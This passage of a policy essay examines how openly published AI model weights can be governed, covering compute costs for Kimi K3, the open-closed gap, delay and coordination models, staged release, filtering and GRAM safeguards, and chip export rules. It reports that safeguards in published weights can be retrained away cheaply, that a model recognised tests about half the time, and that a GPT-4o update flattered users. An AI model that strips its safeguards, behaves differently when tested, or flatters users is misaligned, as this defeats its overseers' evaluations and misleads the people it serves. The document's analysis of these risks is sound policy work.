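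A developer can't publish a general-purpose model for computer security alone. The same weights may also contain knowledge of biology that attackers can use once they remove the model's refusals. So even if the letter is right about hacking, the developer may have to judge whether publication is safe by the field in which attackers have the largest advantage.

Astral Codex Ten argues for waiting anyway. Its author expects AI to make attacks somewhat more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and governments to react strongly to the first serious incident. He points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero. A government that banned open weights after an incident couldn't retrieve the models people had already downloaded, but if he is right about the order of events, those would be the less dangerous ones. He admits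 this may fail if attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody attempts one before AI makes them vastly more effective. Past attacks are also weaker evidence than they look, because most of the attackers lacked the skill that a capable model could give them.

Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Shepard and Eastland report that David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of lobbying to hold back Chinese competitors, which Amodei denied. These interests don't settle the dispute, but they mean that each side's confidence adds little to the evidence it presents.

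### Publishing on one person's word

Unless code is stolen or leaked, it becomes open because someone decides to publish it. People usually answer the case against a sole decider by claiming that open code makes restrictions pointless, but the more truth there is in that claim, the more important the decision to publish is. If publication lets anyone launch the system, a director who alone decides to publish it has launched it on behalf of everyone who might use it.

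An approval rule that covers only the company's own use of a system therefore leaves a large risk uncontrolled. In the earlier example, each person has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking an unsafe system safe, and ten outsiders could run it. If three people must all agree before the company launches, but the director can publish alone, the chance that somebody launches is still about 6.5 percent. That is the 10 percent chance that the director wrongly publishes, multiplied by the 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten outsiders then wrongly launches the system. If the same three people must also agree before anything is published, the chance drops to 0.1 percent.

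A careful director can do even more damage by publishing a system they correctly think is unsafe so that others can help find the problem. The chance of a launch is then the full 65 percent, even though the director meant to ask for a review, as Hibbard recommended, and never approved a launch.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers have no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly, and that safety practices differ greatly between developers and between countries. It proposes several levels of openness between fully closed and fully open, with a model's level depending on how safe its developer can show it to be.

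Keeping a system closed is also a decision that the director makes alone and that affects everyone, which is a good reason to let other people challenge secrecy as well. But a developer can't undo publishing a model, while one who wrongly keeps it closed can still publish it later, though the delay may do some harm to users and defenders.

Reviewing a model for publication is also harder than reviewing it as a product, because reviewers can't assume that its safeguards will stay in place or that the company will be watching. They have to consider what the least careful person with a copy could turn the model into, using methods that may not exist yet.

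## Who else could run the system, and what restricting one developer gains

Even the least careful person with a copy of a model needs hardware to run it. The open-source programs that people had in mind in 2010 mostly ran on an ordinary computer. The strongest published models of 2026 need a server that rents for about $55,000 a month, and using one to drive self-improvement costs far more. The benefit of restricting one developer therefore depends on how many others have the hardware and how far they are behind that developer.

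### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that it uses only 104 billion of them at a time. But the machine running it has to keep all 2.8 trillion in fast memory, because the next word may need a different set. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes.

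vLLM is a widely used program for running AI models, and the project's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for running Kimi K3. It warns that the model barely fits on them, and that anyone using the smaller B200 needs at least sixteen. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Eight cost $76 an hour, or about $55,000 a month.

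Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 efficiently. The Chinese writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, priced those at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. They would draw about 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's electricity supply can deliver. He argues that K3 is being given away to people who can't afford the hardware to run it.

People with less money can run weaker models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a September report by Mozilla. On a general capability index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

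Moonshot AI's licence for K3 hardly restricts anyone who has the hardware. They can run the model, modify it and train it further. Large companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement, but the licence exempts internal use, so a company could use K3 for its own AI research without paying Moonshot or telling anyone.

Running thousands of copies costs more, though less than a thousand times as much, because one set of chips can process many requests at once. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user reported that K3, running on 16 H200s (an older Nvidia chip), handled 54 requests at once and produced about 147 tokens (words or parts of words) a second in total. That is about two words a second for each request.

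At that rate, 1,000 agents would need about 300 H200s, which cost around $1.2 million a month at Nebius's price of $5.40 per GPU per hour. Matching the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform would take about 8,900 H200s and $35 million a month.

This figure is probably much too high for a skilled operator. The user's setup cost about $163 per million tokens of output, while Moonshot sold K3's output for $15 per million. If Moonshot's price covers its costs, the same output from 30,000 agents could cost about $3 million a month, plus the charge for what they read. Agents doing serious research would also need to write faster than two words a second, which would raise the cost. Thousands of agents would be too expensive for a hobbyist, but a large company or a rich government could still easily pay for them.

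### What it costs to improve it

Agents doing AI research also need chips for their experiments, which helps explain why Anthropic's progress has sped up much less than its staff's estimated productivity has risen.

Small experiments are affordable. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* reports that a company was looking for 128 H200s to train and fine-tune a model with 300 billion parameters. Renting that many at Nebius's price would cost about $500,000 a month. With that much hardware, a developer could remove K3's refusals, train it for a particular job, or test new methods on smaller models.

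Training a successor from scratch, by contrast, would cost around $70 million if it had K3's 104 billion active parameters and learned from 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumed figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 5,000 H200s would take about three and a half months to do this.

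The final run is only part of the cost. If researchers first tested 30 ideas on runs a twentieth of that size, the tests alone would cost more than $100 million. Self-improvement means repeating both the tests and the final run for each new generation of models, which are usually larger.

| Task | Hardware | Rent at October 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of K3 | 8 B300s | $55,000 a month |
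| Run 1,000 agents | About 300 H200s | $1.2 million a month, perhaps a tenth of that if run efficiently |
| Run 30,000 agents | About 8,900 H200s | $35 million a month, perhaps a tenth of that if run efficiently |
| Test ideas on smaller models | 128 H200s | $500,000 a month |
| Train one successor of K3's size | 5,000 H200s for 3.5 months | $70 million, plus experiments |

Leading the field costs even more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars. It reports that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them have had little success. Moonshot, a startup, presumably spent far less and still got close to the leaders, so catching up seems much cheaper than leading.

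Running a model and training one also draw on different parts of the chip rental market. Separate copies of a model can run in separate buildings, but a big training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk wrote in December that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected blocks. Musk rents chips and rents them out, so he knows the market but also has an interest in it. If he is right, running a published model is getting cheaper while training its successor is getting more expensive.

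How few people could drive self-improvement also depends on how much computing power further AI progress requires, which is disputed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the argument of sceptics such as Ramez Naam that research has diminishing returns, so faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues instead that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within three years through great persistence. If he is right, a group with a published model and modest hardware might find improvements that need little computing power and that everyone else had missed, but if the sceptics are right, the model's weights are of little use for self-improvement without an enormous data centre.

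Publication probably most helps organisations that have a data centre but no good model, such as a government, a cloud provider, or one of the companies that spent billions without much success. There are far fewer of them than people who could rent eight chips, but they could do the most with a copy of the system.

China has skilled developers but fewer chips. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A training run that took 100 days at Colossus 2 would take almost four years at Horinger. But this comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese developers may have access to chips elsewhere. Digital Trends reports that White House officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on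 restricted Nvidia hardware, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

### How far published models trail closed ones

In most of the recent measurements, the best published models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates four months. The gap was about a year in 2024, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*.

Mozilla calculated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a human. Mozilla also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That seems unlikely, partly because open developers learn from the closed models they are trying to catch. Mozilla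 campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

In tests of computer security, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute had fewer network scenarios and treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence. But a long attack also tests whether a model can keep to a plan, which is closer to what a research agent has to do.

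The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, he takes the date its weights became public and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed version of a general index. By this method, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). The gap is therefore short just after an open model comes out and then grows until the next one.

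These numbers depend heavily on the test. Raschka's method puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, 71 days behind. Epoch AI found at the time that the model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Such different results for the same model are a good reason not to treat any single estimate of the gap as exact.

K3 also shows how much the gap varies between skills. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it scored 1,543 points on a test of office work with spreadsheets and presentations, second only to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. It took almost an hour per task. It beat every other model at building the visible part of websites, but The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90 percent.

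In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's ability to attack computers. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given a known flaw. K3 scored 32 percent and the leading American models 76 percent. K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, did so 20 times.

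In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never interfered, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Someone who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed.

None of these tests measures how well K3 does AI research, the ability that matters most for self-improvement. A general index can miss a big difference in that ability, as Anthropic's Model 2 showed. K3 did worst on hard mathematics and long attacks, which are closer to research than web design is. In July, Zvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

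Measuring the gap between public releases also leaves out the time a company keeps a model to itself. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so a competitor that matched it three months after its release would have been about seven months behind, counting from when Anthropic could first have used Mythos for research.

### What followers learn from the leader

Followers would probably be further behind if the leading companies didn't sell access to their models, because followers can train their own models on the answers they get. This method, called distillation, costs less than original research because the leader has already run the experiments that failed.

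Digital Trends reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. K3's scores partly fit this accusation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics and cyberattacks, compared with its excellent results on popular tests, could be a sign of distillation. A model that copies another model's good answers may learn to do familiar tasks well without gaining all the ability that produced those answers.

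But distillation can't explain all of K3's progress. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, and shut off access to Fable 5 for more than two of those weeks. Moonshot must have done most of the training before it could query Fable 5, though it could have used earlier Claude models. thezvi thinks distillation clearly played a part but attributes many of K3's gains to its size, which was the largest of any open model so far.

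A company can protect its lead by keeping its best model private, which makes distillation harder. But this creates a different danger if its staff keep using the model to build the next one, because the company then pulls further ahead with fewer outsiders watching.

### How much time holding back one developer buys

If the leading developer agrees not to launch a system for a time T, and the next developer is a time L behind, the first launch is delayed by the smaller of T and L.

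If a rival is two months behind the leader and the leader holds back for one month, the leader still launches first, one month late. If the leader holds back for 12 months, the rival launches after two, so the last ten months of the hold don't delay the first launch.

Publication shortens L. If the leader publishes its weights and then promises not to launch the system, anyone with enough hardware can launch it the same day, so the promise gains almost nothing. Models that other developers publish also limit L. Because K3.1 Pro is available, nobody with enough hardware needs to be much more than three months behind the best public model by Raschka's measure. This applies to running a system, and a rival that also has to do the research and train a successor may need much longer, especially if it lacks chips.

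The rule assumes that the rival is willing to launch as soon as it can and that its pace does not depend on what the leader does. In particular, the rival must not be learning from the leader.

If the rival is copying answers from the leader's model, a hold can gain more than L, the leader's lead. Suppose L is two months and the rival would progress at half its usual speed without new answers to copy. It would then need four months to catch up, so a 12-month hold would gain four months. A hold could also gain less than L if the leader's impatient researchers left for the rival, or if investors gave the rival more money because it now had a chance to win. If this doubled the rival's usual speed, it would catch up in one month, and the hold would gain only one month.

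Slowing several developers at once can delay the first launch much longer than slowing only one. Suppose four companies lead the field, and the second, third and fourth are one, two and three months behind the first. A fifth developer is eight months behind the first. If only the leader holds back for a year, the first launch comes one month later. If only one of the other three holds back, the date of the first launch doesn't change. If all four hold back for a year, the first launch comes eight months later.

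Two months would still be worth having if people used them well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A single company with a two-month lead can provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that time.

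### What the models of delay find

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate covers one company, whose researchers keep working during the delay, so the run can use what they learn in the meantime.

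A waiting period is shorter but has a larger effect, because while it lasts, a new model can't speed up research on the next one. The group expects that Anthropic's 14-day rule, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cover every frontier company. The group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It assumes that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and it calls these assumptions generous.

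Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months. Superintelligence is a later milestone than the automation of AI research, so this result is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it looks. It falls within the project's range of three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait is repeated for each new model. Suppose it takes three successive models to reach superintelligence, and each speeds up work on the next. Three 60-day waits would add 180 days if no useful work happened during them. The real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the older models.

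The AI Futures Project's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and the group stresses that they are very uncertain. They also depend on how much AI speeds up research. If the sceptics are right that it adds little, a company would lose little time by going without the newest model for two months. A waiting period would therefore cause the most delay when AI greatly speeds up research, which is when people would most want one.

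A company's lead over its rivals still limits how much it can delay AI progress by waiting alone. If only Anthropic waited 60 days before using each new model, its own progress might be delayed by several months, but a rival a few weeks behind would overtake it. The world's progress would be delayed by the full 126 days only if every developer close to the front also waited.

### Others will launch anyway

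A director can use these numbers to argue against any restraint. If rivals are only weeks behind, a company that holds back gains only weeks and may lose customers, investors and its best researchers. In the example with four companies, restraint by the leader alone gains one month, and restraint by any one of the others gains nothing. All four directors could be right about this, and all four would launch, even if each preferred the eight months they could have gained by all holding back.

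Companies have written this reasoning into their rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause. Rodriguez also reports that after OpenAI paused its largest training run for Astra, safety testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company still released it.

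In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The letter doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown, which probably helps explain how people who disagree about one could sign it.

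Joint tools would let each company promise to wait if the others did, and check that they had. Companies can't easily arrange this by themselves, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In a note with his signature, Sutskever said the effort will work only if it is international, and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

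The argument that others will launch anyway is also weaker than it sounds if each system is dangerous in itself. Suppose every launch has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one rival will certainly launch, the risk is 5 percent. A second launch raises it to 9.75 percent, adding almost as much risk as the first. The second company is excused by its rival's launch only if the danger comes mainly from whoever is first, or if both systems would fail for the same reason and in the same circumstances. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason not to assume that different companies' systems would fail in the same way, since OpenAI's models did damage that other companies' models did not.

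The director can answer that somebody has to be in front and that it had better be a careful company. A hold that gains two months could indeed leave a more reckless developer in the lead. Whether the hold is still worthwhile depends on how much more reckless that developer is. If the rival's system has a 6 percent chance of disaster and the careful company's has a 5 percent chance, two months of safety research could easily outweigh the difference. If the rival's has a 30 percent chance, staying in front may be better. But every director thinks their own company is the careful one, so somebody else should check the comparison.

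Restraint can also set an example. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that companies copy each other. But OpenAI may have been planning it already, and letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Both companies also delayed training runs, but nobody has shown that either decision influenced the other.

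Amodei also gains from the solution he prefers. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would benefit a company near the front, like his. That doesn't make him wrong, but competitors who are behind will notice that the slowdown would preserve everyone's current position.

People make the same argument about China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which American officials see that they are losing control of AI, while analysts keep insisting that China will carry on if America slows down alone. Part of the analysts' claim can be checked. China can certainly continue its research, and its best models are only months behind. But if its largest data centres have only a small fraction of the capacity of America's, its AI may not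 be able to improve itself nearly as fast, and an American slowdown could gain more time than the gap between published models suggests.

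## What can still be governed when a system is openly developed

Even when a system is open, someone has to accept the code, pay for the training run, upload the weights and supply the chips before anyone uses it to improve itself. Any of these people can refuse, but others can get around them. Doing so is usually cheap for someone who wants to run a published model and expensive for someone who wants to train its successor.

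### Inside the project

In most open-source projects, a few maintainers choose which changes go into the official version of the code, though anyone can propose one. Larger projects often belong to a foundation that owns the name and the servers and sets the voting rules. At the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain much of the software behind the web, one qualified voter can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason. But nobody can veto a release, which goes ahead if at least three members of the project's committee vote for it and they outnumber those against.

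Apache makes publishing a release easier than changing the code, which works because it can follow a bad release with a corrected one. An AI project that publishes weights can't recall them, so it would need to make publication harder than changing the code, by allowing a veto over it.

These rules bind only the official version. Somebody who loses a vote can fork the project, as the developers of LibreOffice did. The foundation keeps the trademark and the servers, so the fork may lose some users, but it has all the code.

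An attacker can also get past the approval process by becoming one of the reviewers. In 2024 a software engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust and becoming one of the project's reviewers. Freund found the back door before most systems had installed it, which is a point in favour of open code, but the project's own review had not caught it.

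Forking was an even bigger problem for a project like OpenCog than it is today, because OpenCog's developers expected the code itself to become the AI. Someone who forks today's training code doesn't get a trained model, and training one like Kimi K3 costs tens of millions of dollars. Whoever pays for the chips in a community project therefore has the strongest veto, even without a vote on the code.

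ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that most of the leading open-weight developers publish their weights but keep their training data and training code private. Unlike a community project, a company like Moonshot is in the same position as a closed developer until it uploads the weights, because it alone decides what to train, whether its staff may use the model for research and when to publish it. A board or a regulator could have a veto over each of these decisions. The argument that open code makes such restrictions pointless doesn't apply until the company publishes.

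### Tests and staged access

The last good chance to refuse to release a model is just before publication. Because outsiders can retrain a published model, the developer has to test it first by attacking it as a hostile outsider would, including by retraining it.

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as good as they could make it at biological and computer attacks. They then compared the results with o3, a closed model the company already offered. The retrained versions did worse than o3, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. This is a sensible test, but it shows only what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2025. An attacker can keep the weights and try again whenever somebody invents a better method.

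A developer can also publish in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, with the largest last, and watched for misuse in between. That August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two graduate students published their own copy of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Copying a leading model costs far more today, but a developer that delays publication still can't stop a competitor from publishing something similar.

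For a current model, the obvious first stage is to sell access and keep the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) recommends trying partial access before full release, so that developers can see unexpected uses and change their plans. It compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw the larger version of gpt-oss in the same way. That model is downloaded more than three million times a month.

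Customers normally use a model with its safeguards on, so a few months of sales without incident are weak evidence of what people could do with the safeguards off. The developer would learn more by letting selected outsiders retrain the model on the developer's own machines, where it can still end the experiment. Giving them the weights is much riskier. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

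### Licences and hosting sites

A licence is permission with conditions. If someone breaks the conditions, the developer has to find out, identify the person and sue them in a court that has power over them. This works fairly well against a company with a legal department and something to lose, so Moonshot can expect large cloud companies to sign an agreement before they sell access to K3.

A licence does almost nothing to deter someone who already intends to commit a serious crime. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People who make such images already risk prison, so the terms of a licence won't stop them. A clause that forbids using a model to build its successor might restrain a listed company, but not a foreign government.

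Hosting sites such as Hugging Face have a more practical kind of power, because most people download models from them. A site can refuse to host a model, ask users to identify themselves or delete a version modified for crime. This makes the model harder to find, which probably stops many casual users. But deleting a page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. Deletion could prevent most of the copying if the site acts in the first hour, but after a month it mainly inconveniences people who haven't downloaded the model yet.

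### Safeguards inside the weights

A safeguard has to be in the weights to survive publication, and even there it may not last. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards. They conclude that someone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards in any model. The realistic aim is to make this difficult. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, is a co-author of the paper.

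Several recent experiments tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

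The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the information that filtering had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

That is a large improvement, but the attack needed little computing. It would take a single H100 about nine hours, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Even for a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters, the computing would cost only about $700 at the October rental price. An attacker may find it harder to collect the right 300 million tokens and to know whether the resulting advice is correct.

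Filtering also didn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The researchers added a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material breaks down. This helped, but none of the defences they tested survived an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general habits such as rudeness. One team found that filtering had not worked for gpt-oss. Nobody knows yet whether filtering can separate attacking computers from defending them, since both use much of the same knowledge.

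A filtered model is also less useful to people with a good reason to want the missing knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both from one run. AE Studio, a research company, did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

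A training method called GRAM adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. Ordinary text trains the main weights. On virology text, training always updates the virology module but updates the main weights only some of the time (half the time in the most realistic experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore tends to collect in that module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories.

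Roland and colleagues tried this on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model, they made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering would have, with little effect on anything else. A method for erasing the knowledge after training did much worse, because a little retraining brought most of it back.

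GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, which matters because no developer can label everything correctly. The researchers measured how much a model still knew about a subject by finding the point in ordinary training at which a normal model predicted text on that subject equally well. That point was 85 percent of the way through training for filtering and 60 percent for GRAM. The GRAM model was therefore still far from ignorant of the subject, though part of the 60 percent reflects general skill with language.

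The published tests are still far from a real release. K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model it offers and may never do so.

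If it does work at full size, a developer could publish a model that is good at computer security but lacks knowledge of biological viruses. That would remove one of the strongest objections to open weights, but it would do much less about self-improvement, because AI research consists mostly of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, which customers also want from a model. Lisp is easy to remove because hardly anything else depends on it, whereas a developer that removed the ability to program would have little left worth publishing. Neither team tested removing anything like research skill.

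### Chips

Since the ability to do AI research will probably stay in published weights, hardware is the most promising place to stop a self-improvement effort. Goertzel and Pitt doubted in 2012 that governments could enforce any ban on advanced AI. They argued that other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away but could hardly tell that somebody was building an AI. This is less true now, because thousands of chips in one place need a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

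American export controls already limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Some companies got around this by renting chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against that. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, Russia or another listed country access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s or H200s. The rule takes effect once it is published in the Federal Register.

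Training a successor of K3's size on 750 H200s would take about two years. But the same chips could run about 2,500 copies of K3 as research agents, or perhaps ten times as many with a skilled operator. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, and separate agents don't need to be linked to each other the way chips in a training run do. As reported, the rule would let a company rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected buildings and run more than 20,000 agents without a licence.

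Companies also evade the controls. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China. The new rule therefore requires data centres to check who owns their customers and requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries with a high risk of diversion.

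These export controls are meant to keep America ahead. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says he hopes the rule will "help protect America's lead in the AI race". With a longer lead, an American pause could delay the first launch for longer, but export controls don't make any American company pause, and they help safety only if somebody uses the extra time.

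The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would apply to everyone, because any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Even a hospital running its own copy of K3 would have to let inspectors in, because the eight B300s that run one copy have about as much computing power as 20 H100s.

A cap on computing for AI research would not restrict other uses, such as a hospital's, but enforcing it would require inspectors to know what the chips are doing. That is difficult because an agent writing code for a bank looks much like one writing code for a training run. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to prepare for this sort of limit without imposing it yet. They would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives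 to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the use of existing AI. They also want more work on technology that would let rival countries check each other's compliance. They aren't certain, however, that slowing down would do more good than harm.

| Who is doing what | US chip rule | Declared clusters above 16 H100s | Cap on AI research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
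| Hobbyist running a small model on one chip | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hospital running one copy of K3 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese company running 2,500 research agents | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if inspectors can recognise research |
| Chinese company training a successor to K3 in rented data centres within four months | Covered | Covered | Covered |
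| American company training the same model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

### Open models in European and American law

The EU AI Act exempts developers from much of its required technical documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and a description of how it works. The exemption ends once the Act classifies the model as a systemic risk, normally when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

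People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally count as its developer only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. If the Commission had a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, companies would have to stop selling access to it, but people would keep their copies.

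California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act have no general exemption for open weights. Both require large developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, which implies that some developers will release theirs. Under the FRONTIER Act, "deploying" a model includes letting others copy and modify it. Obernolte's text also lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, even if customers have been using the model for months.

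The assessment may come too late, though. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the developer has to publish its report on the model before or when it deploys the model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model before publication, but might first hear about it when the weights are already online. Same-day notice is reasonable for a service the developer can switch off, but for weights Congress could require a month's notice, which would be a small burden on an honest developer and give officials a chance to act.

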